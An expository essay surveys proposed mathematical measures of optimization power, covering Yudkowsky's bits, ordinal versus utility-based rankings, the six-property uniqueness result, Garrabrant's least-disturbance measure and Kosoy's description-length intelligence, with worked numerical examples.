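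For any utilities that fit the ordering, with the worst state at 0, we can construct a reference distribution whose bits equal those utilities. We do this by setting the probability of doing at least as well as a state with utility u to 2⁻ᵘ. For utilities of 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the reference probabilities are about 0.50, 0.04, 0.40 and 0.07, which add up to 1 before rounding. Expected bits are then 0.55 for A1 and 0.89 for A2, the same as the expected utilities. So anyone free to choose the reference distribution can obtain any ranking of systems that a utility function that fits the ordering would give.

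Taking the logarithm can also change which system ranks higher. With reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, A1 has more expected bits than A2, 1.82 to 1.72. But the reference agent matches A1 with probability 0.45 and A2 with probability only 0.31, so A2 wins the benchmark comparison. The two comparisons use the same reference distribution but disagree because the benchmark comparison averages probabilities, while expected bits average their logarithms. The logarithm is usually chosen because it makes the measure additive, but that doesn't justify averaging it over uncertain results.

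Altair's counterfactual optimization has the same problem. It subtracts a starting score and an average default, which, as Bagiński points out, are the same for every system under comparison. The system with the highest expected bits at the chosen time therefore still ranks first.

An observer can estimate a reference distribution by watching what happens without either system, whereas a utility function depends on someone's attitudes to risk. As with the tidying robot, observers who agree on the reference case get the same number of bits, even if they disagree about which lottery they would rather have. But this method ranks the systems by how improbable their results are on average, and we need a further argument to show that this is the right way to rank them.

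### How much Bagiński's conclusion defeats

Bagiński then adds up expected bits over time, perhaps with less weight on later moments. The best system is the one with the highest expected total. Researchers in reinforcement learning define success the same way, but with a numerical reward instead of bits. Bagiński argues that because most interesting environments are unpredictable in practice, the ordinal definition has to become a form of reward or value maximization before anyone can use it to measure optimization. He says this casts some doubt on how useful the definition is.

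His argument does show that the ordering alone cannot rank all systems. The order-only rules either leave pairs like A1 and A2 unranked, depend on a chosen quantile or level, or produce cycles. But this does not make rewards necessary, because an observer who is willing to choose a quantile can rank every pair without putting numbers on the states. Altair also had not claimed that the ordering alone would rank all systems, and he said in the discussion of utility functions that he had been working entirely in deterministic settings.

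We can describe how a single system moves up or down the ranking using only the ordering and the system's probabilities. Suppose A1 and A2 both start from the third best state. A1 never falls below its start and rises above it half the time, so its result dominates the start. A2 rises with probability 0.99 and falls with probability 0.01. Relabelling the levels would not change any of these statements. The two systems are hard to compare because A1 is safer but A2 rises more often.

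Uncertainty makes "reliably" harder to define. Suppose machine T sometimes turns coins the wrong way. At each step, it turns a tail to heads with probability 0.9 and a head to tails with probability 0.1, and does nothing if there is no such coin to turn. The table shows the chances when the tray starts with three tails.

| Step | At least one head | At least two heads | Three heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
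| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.981 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.981 | 0.956 | 0.729 |
| Long run | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.889 |

No chance ever falls from one row to the next, so each distribution dominates the one before, and T climbs under every utility function that agrees with the ordering. If the tray starts with one head, the long-run chances are the same, but the result never dominates the start, because there is always a small chance of having no heads. Dominance is too strict here. It is more sensible to say that in the long run the tray is above its start with probability 0.988, and to let the observer decide, without needing a utility function, what probability is high enough.

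She should compare the tray with its start, though, as well as with the previous step. Another machine adds a head at each step and, after reaching three heads, resets the tray to three tails. The tray moves up for three steps, and the fourth undoes all the gains. If she doesn't know where in this cycle the tray is, and thinks all four levels equally likely, the tray is always more likely than not to be higher than it was one step earlier. Yet after four steps it is exactly where it began. This is the same kind of circle as with the dice, and dominance correctly shows no change.

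Bagiński ends with an open question he credits to Altair: under what conditions does a complete ordering of states lead to a complete, or nearly complete, ordering of trajectories, without real-valued scores? A good answer would help compare deterministic systems, since each follows a single trajectory from a given start. It wouldn't settle the case of A1 and A2, because a system affected by chance produces a lottery over trajectories. An ordering of trajectories leaves many of these lotteries unranked, for the same reason that an ordering of states leaves many lotteries over states unranked.

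## What changes when a utility function is used instead

Expected bits can rank uncertain systems such as Bagiński's A1 and A2, but they don't depend on how much better one state is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely without optimization. A system that reaches the second best scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits, whether the utilities are 0, 9 and 10 or 0, 1 and 10. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel argue that the system should get more credit in the first case, where the second best outcome is nearly as good as the best.

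Altair had made a similar complaint in *mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), long before he defined optimization by an ordering alone. He compared two processes that reach equally good states and have the same probability of something better, so both get the same number of bits however good or bad the other states are. Yet a process seems less impressive if the better states it missed are enormously better, and more impressive if the worse states it avoided are enormously worse.

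### Armstrong's objections

In the same year, Stuart Armstrong reached the issue of the size of gains by a different route in *How to measure optimisation power*. He used eight equally likely states, X0 to X7, with utilities from 0 to 7. Reaching X4 scores 1 bit, X6 scores 2 and X7 scores 3. He then tried to score a system that ends in X4 or X7 with equal probability.

Yudkowsky had compared his measure to entropy, so Armstrong first treated the bits that way. The entropy of an even mixture of two distinct states is the average of their entropies plus one bit for not knowing which state it is. The gamble would score 2 + 1 = 3 bits, the same as getting X7 for certain, which can't be right because half of the gamble's outcomes are worse than X7. Without the extra bit, the gamble scores 2 bits, the same as X6. But changing the utilities without changing their order can make the gamble far better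 or far worse than X6.

| Utilities of X4, X6 and X7 | Expected utility of the gamble | Utility of X6 | Bits for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 6, 7 | 5.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 4, 6, 10 trillion | About 5 trillion | 6 | 2 |
| 4, 10 trillion minus 1, 10 trillion | About 5 trillion | About 10 trillion | 2 |

Armstrong also considered treating lotteries themselves as outcomes, with probability spread evenly over all lotteries on the eight states. Reaching X7 for certain then scores infinitely many bits, since no other lottery is as good. If he still averaged the scores, a system that almost always ended in X0 but reached X7 with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ would also score infinitely many bits.

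A commenter replied that nobody should average here, and that an observer can instead score each lottery directly, by the share of lotteries with at least as much expected utility. With only two outcomes, success and failure, a lottery with probability q of success scores −log₂(1 − q) bits, which is 1 bit for a 50% chance and 3.32 bits for a 90% chance. This works, but with more than two outcomes the observer needs utilities to rank the lotteries. Armstrong was uncomfortable with treating lotteries as outcomes, because a lottery is supposed to describe uncertainty about which outcome will occur.

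Armstrong's other objections have less to do with utility. Like the critic with the genome example, he noted that a larger space of possible outputs raises the score without making the task harder. A system that can write a brilliant sonnet scores well if that is all it wants, but badly if it wants to write the sonnet while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. Armstrong thought the system would plausibly be more dangerous with the second goal. He considered measuring what a system achieves when people try to stop it, but a powerful system with nearly impossible goals would score badly on that too. He suggested that the difference between a system's scores with and without opposition might be a better measure of its power.

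Armstrong also worried that the reference distribution gives the probabilities of worlds without the system, whereas the result is a world that contains it. He thought an observer would have to decide which differences to overlook before she could match the two kinds of world. This seems less serious than he feared, because the formula only requires comparing the result with worlds without the system. A complete ordering that covers both kinds of world allows that comparison without matching them.

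### Measures built from expected utility

Altair's 2012 post proposes a measure based on how fast expected utility rises. Let E be expected utility and E′ its rate of change. Altair wanted the measure to be positive when E rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted a constant value of the measure to mean exponential growth, because he thought it natural for optimizers to improve themselves. E′ alone has the right sign, but a constant E′ gives only linear growth. A constant E′/E gives exponential growth, but E′/E is positive when E is negative and falling. He therefore chose E′/|E|, although he found the absolute value ad hoc.

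This ratio changes when someone adds a constant to all the utilities. If E is 10 and rises at a rate of 1, the ratio is 0.1. Adding 90 to every utility makes it 0.01, although the preferences are the same. Altair suggested that utility might have a natural zero, namely having no resources, since a process without any can't do anything. He took this as a sign that there is more to utility than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An observer can get the same effect without revising the theory of utility by subtracting the utility of a chosen outcome, such as having no resources, from E. Added constants then cancel, but the result depends on the outcome she chose.

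One commenter preferred plain E′, arguing that utility can grow exponentially only because a system's optimization power can grow too, so there was no reason to call the power constant. Another proposed comparing an AI's actual output with random output. If the AI acts only through a one-gigabit connection, an observer could average the expected utility over all the signals it might send in a second and subtract that from the expected utility of the signal it does send. Dividing by the standard deviation across signals makes the result independent of the utility scale. Altair doubted that random output was a neutral baseline, because a car whose controls move at random hits things, while a car with no driver stays still.

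A participant in the 2023 discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* recommended replacing bits with a utility-based measure and suggested two. The first is the system's gain in utility over the reference distribution, measured in standard deviations. The second divides the gain by the largest gain possible, so it equals 1 at the best outcome. The participant thought the first might suit weak optimizers and the second strong ones, which come close to the maximum. The second requires utility to have an upper limit.

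Someone else suggested keeping the bits and measuring how rare the system's expected utility would be under the reference distribution. If utility follows a bell curve, an expected utility one standard deviation above the mean scores 2.65 bits. Someone replied that this is just Yudkowsky's measure, and the proposer agreed. That is true when the system's outcome is certain, but not when it is a lottery. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the reference distribution and are worth 0, 3 and 4. A system with an even chance of the best and the worst has an expected utility of 2. Two of the three outcomes are worth at least that, so it scores 0.58 bits. If the middle outcome is worth 1 instead, only one of the three is worth at least 2, and the score is 1.58 bits, although the ordering hasn't changed.

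### Weighting the bits by utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to bring utility into Yudkowsky's formula itself. In place of the reference probability of doing at least as well, they used the share of expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, counting each outcome's utility from the worst outcome upward. With w as the worst outcome,

score(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all y ].

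Adding a constant to the utilities or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the score. But the formula doesn't solve the problem that motivated it. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so with three outcomes the second best always scores 0 bits. The best scores 0.93 bits if the utilities are 0, 9 and 10, but only 0.14 if they are 0, 1 and 10. Moving from second best to best therefore adds more bits when the gain in utility is smaller.

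The two researchers rejected the measure for a different reason. An outcome that can't happen can change the score. They wrote that adding a terrible outcome with zero probability could make the score arbitrarily low, but under their formula the score approaches the ordinary bits of optimization as that outcome gets worse. This happens because the real outcomes all end up with nearly the same utility relative to the impossible one, so each one's weight depends almost entirely on its probability. With utilities of 0, 9 and 10, adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises the second best outcome from 0 to 0.58 bits and the best from 0.93 to 1.58. Their objection still holds, since an event that never happens shouldn't affect how much credit a system gets.

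### Utility as description length

John Wentworth found another connection between utility and bits. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* presents it, each outcome gets a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. An efficient code then describes an outcome of probability q in −log₂ q bits, ignoring rounding. Utilities of 0, 3 and 4 give probabilities of 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25, and descriptions of 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so the action with the highest expected utility also gives the result with the shortest description on average.

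However, the number of bits depends on the utility scale. If we double the utilities, the descriptions take 8.33, 2.33 and 0.33 bits, and the gap between the best outcome and the middle one grows from 1 bit to 2. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel concluded that these bits are just units of utility.

A reader suggested that the absolute scale might mean something. Real systems probably don't always choose the best option but choose better ones more often, and the scale could represent how large a difference has to be before a system responds to it. The reader was asked in reply where that scale would come from. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives an answer for a related quantity, how well one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a goal.

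In their example, a mouse can go left or right to look for cheese. Finding it has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. They predict that the mouse chooses each direction with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the utility of going that way and β represents how reliably the mouse pursues cheese. They pick the β that best predicts the mouse's behaviour and measure how much better the prediction is than guessing at random. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

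Doubling the utilities halves the best β, so the predictions and the score stay the same. If β stayed fixed at 1, the average log-probability of the choices of a mouse that always finds the cheese would go from −0.13 to −0.018, and the mouse would seem more goal-directed only because the units changed. But multiplying the utilities by a negative number also leaves the measure unchanged, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit too, even though it moves down an ordering that ranks cheese higher. The paper mentions that attaching a minus sign to results worse than random would fix this.

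### Six requirements

In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel stopped testing formulas one at a time and wrote down what a good one should do. Their measure takes the reference distribution p, the distribution over outcomes that an action produces, and the utility function u. They asked for six properties:

1. The score changes continuously with all three inputs.
2. Multiplying u by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
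3. Adding a constant to u leaves the score unchanged.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its default value scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. If chance decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities. This property is called convex-linearity.

They added an informal seventh criterion, that the measure be interesting and not weird. By "interesting" they meant that it should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly, as Shannon's measure of information led to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about probability directly.

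One commenter doubted the fourth and fifth properties. Suppose someone wants to maximize income and would earn more from a menial job than from successfully robbing a person at gunpoint. The fifth property gives the job a higher score, although the robbery may well be harder. The reply was that a measure could reasonably be about difficulty, but that it also makes sense to want to credit only useful optimization. Yudkowsky's measure likewise can't give the job fewer bits than the robbery when outcomes are ordered by income.

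Proposition 1 of *Optimisation Measures* shows that the six properties leave very little choice. Any measure that has them all must take the form

score = α × (expected utility with the action − expected utility under p),

where α is a positive number that may depend on p and u but not on the action.

In the proof, the sixth property implies that an action's score is the expected value of scores attached to single outcomes. The fifth implies that those outcome scores rank all lotteries the same way as u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that two functions giving the same ranking of lotteries in this way can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, so each outcome's score is αu + c. The fourth requires the default to score zero, which fixes c at −α times the default expected utility. The second and third then require α to shrink in proportion when u is scaled up, and to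 stay the same when a constant is added to u. The first requires α to vary continuously.

The result requires at least two outcomes of different utility, because the properties conflict when a utility function values all outcomes equally. If we shrink all the differences in utility by the same factor, the score must stay the same. But once the differences reach zero, no action changes expected utility, so the score must jump to zero.

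Both measures from the 2023 discussion have this form wherever they are defined. For the measure in standard deviations, α is one divided by the standard deviation of u under p, and for the share of the possible gain, α is one divided by the largest possible gain. The two measures give different numbers but always rank any two actions the same way.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel called their result moderately strong evidence that no measure with the first six properties is interesting. It isn't a proof, because "interesting" has no formal definition and α could depend on p and u in some subtle way. For example, α could be based on the standard deviation, which adding an impossible outcome doesn't affect. The measure would then relate a gain to the variation one would see anyway, which plain expected utility doesn't do, but it would still rank actions the same way.

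A further requirement, suggested in a footnote, would remove most of this freedom in choosing α. If a system goes from one distribution to a second and then to a third, the scores of the two stages should add up to the score of the whole, as they do for relative optimization with a fixed reference distribution. Each stage would use its own starting distribution as the default, so α could differ between stages. For the scores to always add up, α can't depend on the default, which rules out using standard deviations.

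### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, another agent foundations researcher, proposed a measure that does not satisfy the sixth property. An action's score is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution p that would have done at least as well. The size of a change from p to p′ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log₂(p/p′) under p.

Suppose again that outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default, which gives an expected utility of 2.33. An action that makes the middle outcome certain raises it to 3. The least disturbing way to reach 3 is to change the probabilities from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, from worst to best. This costs

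1/3 × (log₂ 2 + log₂ 1 + log₂ 2/3) = 0.14 bits,

so the action scores 0.14 bits. By the same formula, the action's own disturbance is infinite, because it rules out two outcomes that had positive probability. Most of that disturbance was, in the words of *Optimisation Measures*, "wasted motion".

The score of a random choice between actions isn't the average of the actions' scores. Suppose success and failure are equally likely by default. An action that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.74 bits, and doing nothing scores 0. If a fair coin decides between them, success has a probability of 70%, which scores 0.13 bits instead of the average, 0.37. An observer can therefore score a whole lottery but can't divide that score among its outcomes.

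For actions that lower expected utility, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel extended the measure by reversing the comparison. They subtract the least disturbance to the action's own distribution that would bring expected utility back to the default's level. They state that the combined measure has the first five properties, but below the default it doesn't have the fifth. With the same three outcomes, a 2/3 chance of the middle outcome and a 1/3 chance of the worst has an expected utility of 2 and scores −0.047 bits. A 49% chance of the best and a 51% chance of the worst has a lower expected utility, 1.96, but scores −0.025 bits. The second gamble needs a smaller disturbance because its outcomes are further apart, so moving the same amount of probability raises its expected utility more. An alternative in one of their footnotes avoids this by measuring the least disturbance to the default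 needed to do at least as badly as the action, which depends on the action only through its expected utility.

### Where expected bits fail

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel showed that expected bits lack the first, fourth and fifth properties. They aren't continuous, because a tiny change in utility can create a tie and make the score jump. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3.999 and 4, the best one scores 1.58 bits. If the middle utility rises to 4, the top two outcomes tie and the score drops to 0.58. Expected bits also aren't zero at the default.

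The counterexample to the fifth property uses three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, all equally likely by default. It compares getting the middle outcome for certain with an even chance of getting the best or the worst.

| Measure | Middle outcome for certain | Even chance of best and worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | 3 | 2 |
| Expected bits | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Expected bits weighted by utility | 0 | 0.40 |
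| Altair's ratio, using the change from the default | 0.29 | −0.14 |
| Standard deviations gained | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| Share of the possible gain | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Garrabrant's bits | 0.14 | −0.02 |

Both kinds of expected bits favour the gamble, which has the lower expected utility and does worse than the default.

As with A1 and A2, ordinary bits act as utilities, here 0, 0.58 and 1.58. The middle outcome is 37% of the way from worst to best, so an even chance of the two extremes scores higher than the middle outcome for certain. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the middle outcome is 75% of the way up, and the certain outcome is better than the gamble. If the middle outcome had a utility of 1 instead, the gamble would have the higher expected utility, matching the ranking by bits. The ordering and reference distribution are the same in both cases, so no score computed from them alone could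 rank the options correctly in both.

### Whether optimization needs utilities

Altair doesn't regard this as a defect, since he reserves utility functions for agents that choose between lotteries. He told the two researchers that utility functions and optimization are separate concepts. Maximizing a utility function is one kind of optimization, with additional structure. *Optimisation Measures* lists this view among the reasons its project might be misguided. It also lists the opposite worry, that utility functions already measure optimization directly, leaving nothing further to find.

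MacDermott agreed that agents and optimization are distinct, but didn't see why utilities should apply only to agents. An agent weighs states against one another when it decides what to do, so it makes sense to put numbers on those weights. He thought there might also be a meaningful way to weight the states of a process that makes no decisions, such as the ball that gets stuck in some holes more often than in others. Altair answered that he had never needed weights when trying to understand optimization. He also thought that defining what it means for an agent to "try" would take so much extra machinery that the result would be a different concept.

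Gietelink Oldenziel was more willing to follow Altair. He wrote that if optimization is only about orderings, the supposed deficiency of Yudkowsky's definition may not be so large. He used bits of optimization to sketch counterparts of quantities in information theory. The counterpart of entropy is the average score of a distribution measured against itself, and the counterpart of the Kullback–Leibler divergence is an action's expected bits minus that average for the action's own distribution. He still didn't find it obvious why utilities should belong to agents in particular.

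An attractive feature of the sketch is that the default always scores zero. In the counterexample, the certain middle outcome scores 0.58 bits and the gamble scores 0.79 − 0.5 = 0.29, which reverses the order. But getting the worst outcome for certain also scores zero, the same as the default. And on a continuum without ties, every distribution averages 1.44 bits against itself, so this version of entropy doesn't distinguish between distributions.

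Altair's claim that utilities are for lotteries also overlooks that magnitudes can come from comparing changes between states. Pivato (2012) starts from a ranking of such changes, instead of a ranking of states, in *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders*. Someone might judge that going from A to B is a bigger improvement than going from C to D, without considering any gamble. Pivato gives the exact conditions under which a family of cardinal utility functions can represent such a ranking, even one that leaves some changes uncompared.

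A probe that descends ten metres into the crater goes further down than one that descends five, and we can establish this without anyone choosing between lotteries. MacDermott is therefore right that magnitudes can be meaningful without an agent. But the heights don't determine whether a certain descent of five metres is better than an even chance of ten metres or none. An observer who compares these options by average descent adds an attitude to risk, which is the part of a utility function that Altair assigns to agents.

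Removing the units from utilities doesn't make scores comparable between different goals, whatever the source of the utilities. A participant in the 2023 discussion imagined two identical agents, one with an easy task and the other with an impossible one. It isn't clear whether a measure should rate them equally, because they are equally capable, or rate the first higher, because it succeeds. One person who replied leaned toward the second answer. They conceded that such comparisons can be unfair, but saw no reason for this to rule out a measure for a single utility function.

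### Kosoy's comparison

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, found a measure similar to Yudkowsky's while defining what she calls goal-directed intelligence. Her measure applies to a policy, a rule that picks an action after every possible history. Every policy maximizes some utility function, so maximizing one is not by itself a sign of intelligence.

Kosoy therefore compares description lengths. For a given goal and prior (a set of beliefs about the environment), she considers all policies that achieve at least as much expected utility as the policy being measured. That policy has an intelligence of at least g bits if, for some goal and prior, every one of those policies takes at least g bits more to describe than the goal and the prior together. She measures the prior's description length by how far it departs from a standard prior.

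In one version, a policy's complexity includes its computing time and memory as well as the length of its program. Otherwise "find the best policy for this goal" would often be a short description of a policy that takes enormous work to compute. This version uses the logarithm of computing time, so that a brute-force search through n bits adds about as much complexity as writing the n bits into the program.

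Suppose it takes 500 bits to describe the goal and the prior together, and 10,000 bits to describe the shortest policy that does as well as the one being measured. The measured policy's intelligence is then at least 9,500 bits. If the goal were instead to follow that particular policy, describing the goal would take about as many bits as describing the policy, and the difference would be close to zero or negative. Counting the length of an ordering's description protects against fitted goals in the same way.

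Kosoy remarked that, for a fixed goal and prior, her measure is essentially Yudkowsky's with policies as the outcomes. The observer ranks the policies by expected utility and assigns them reference probabilities using a universal prior, which gives each policy a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of its shortest program. Among the policies that do at least as well as the one being measured, the simplest account for most of the probability, so −log₂ of the group's total probability is roughly the length of the simplest one. Kosoy's measure then subtracts the complexity of the goal and the prior, which is constant when both are fixed.

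The sizes of the utilities affect this measure only by determining the order of the policies. Garrabrant's bits work the same way for actions that raise expected utility. In both cases the utility function extends the ordering from states to lotteries, and the measure depends only on that extended ordering and a reference distribution.
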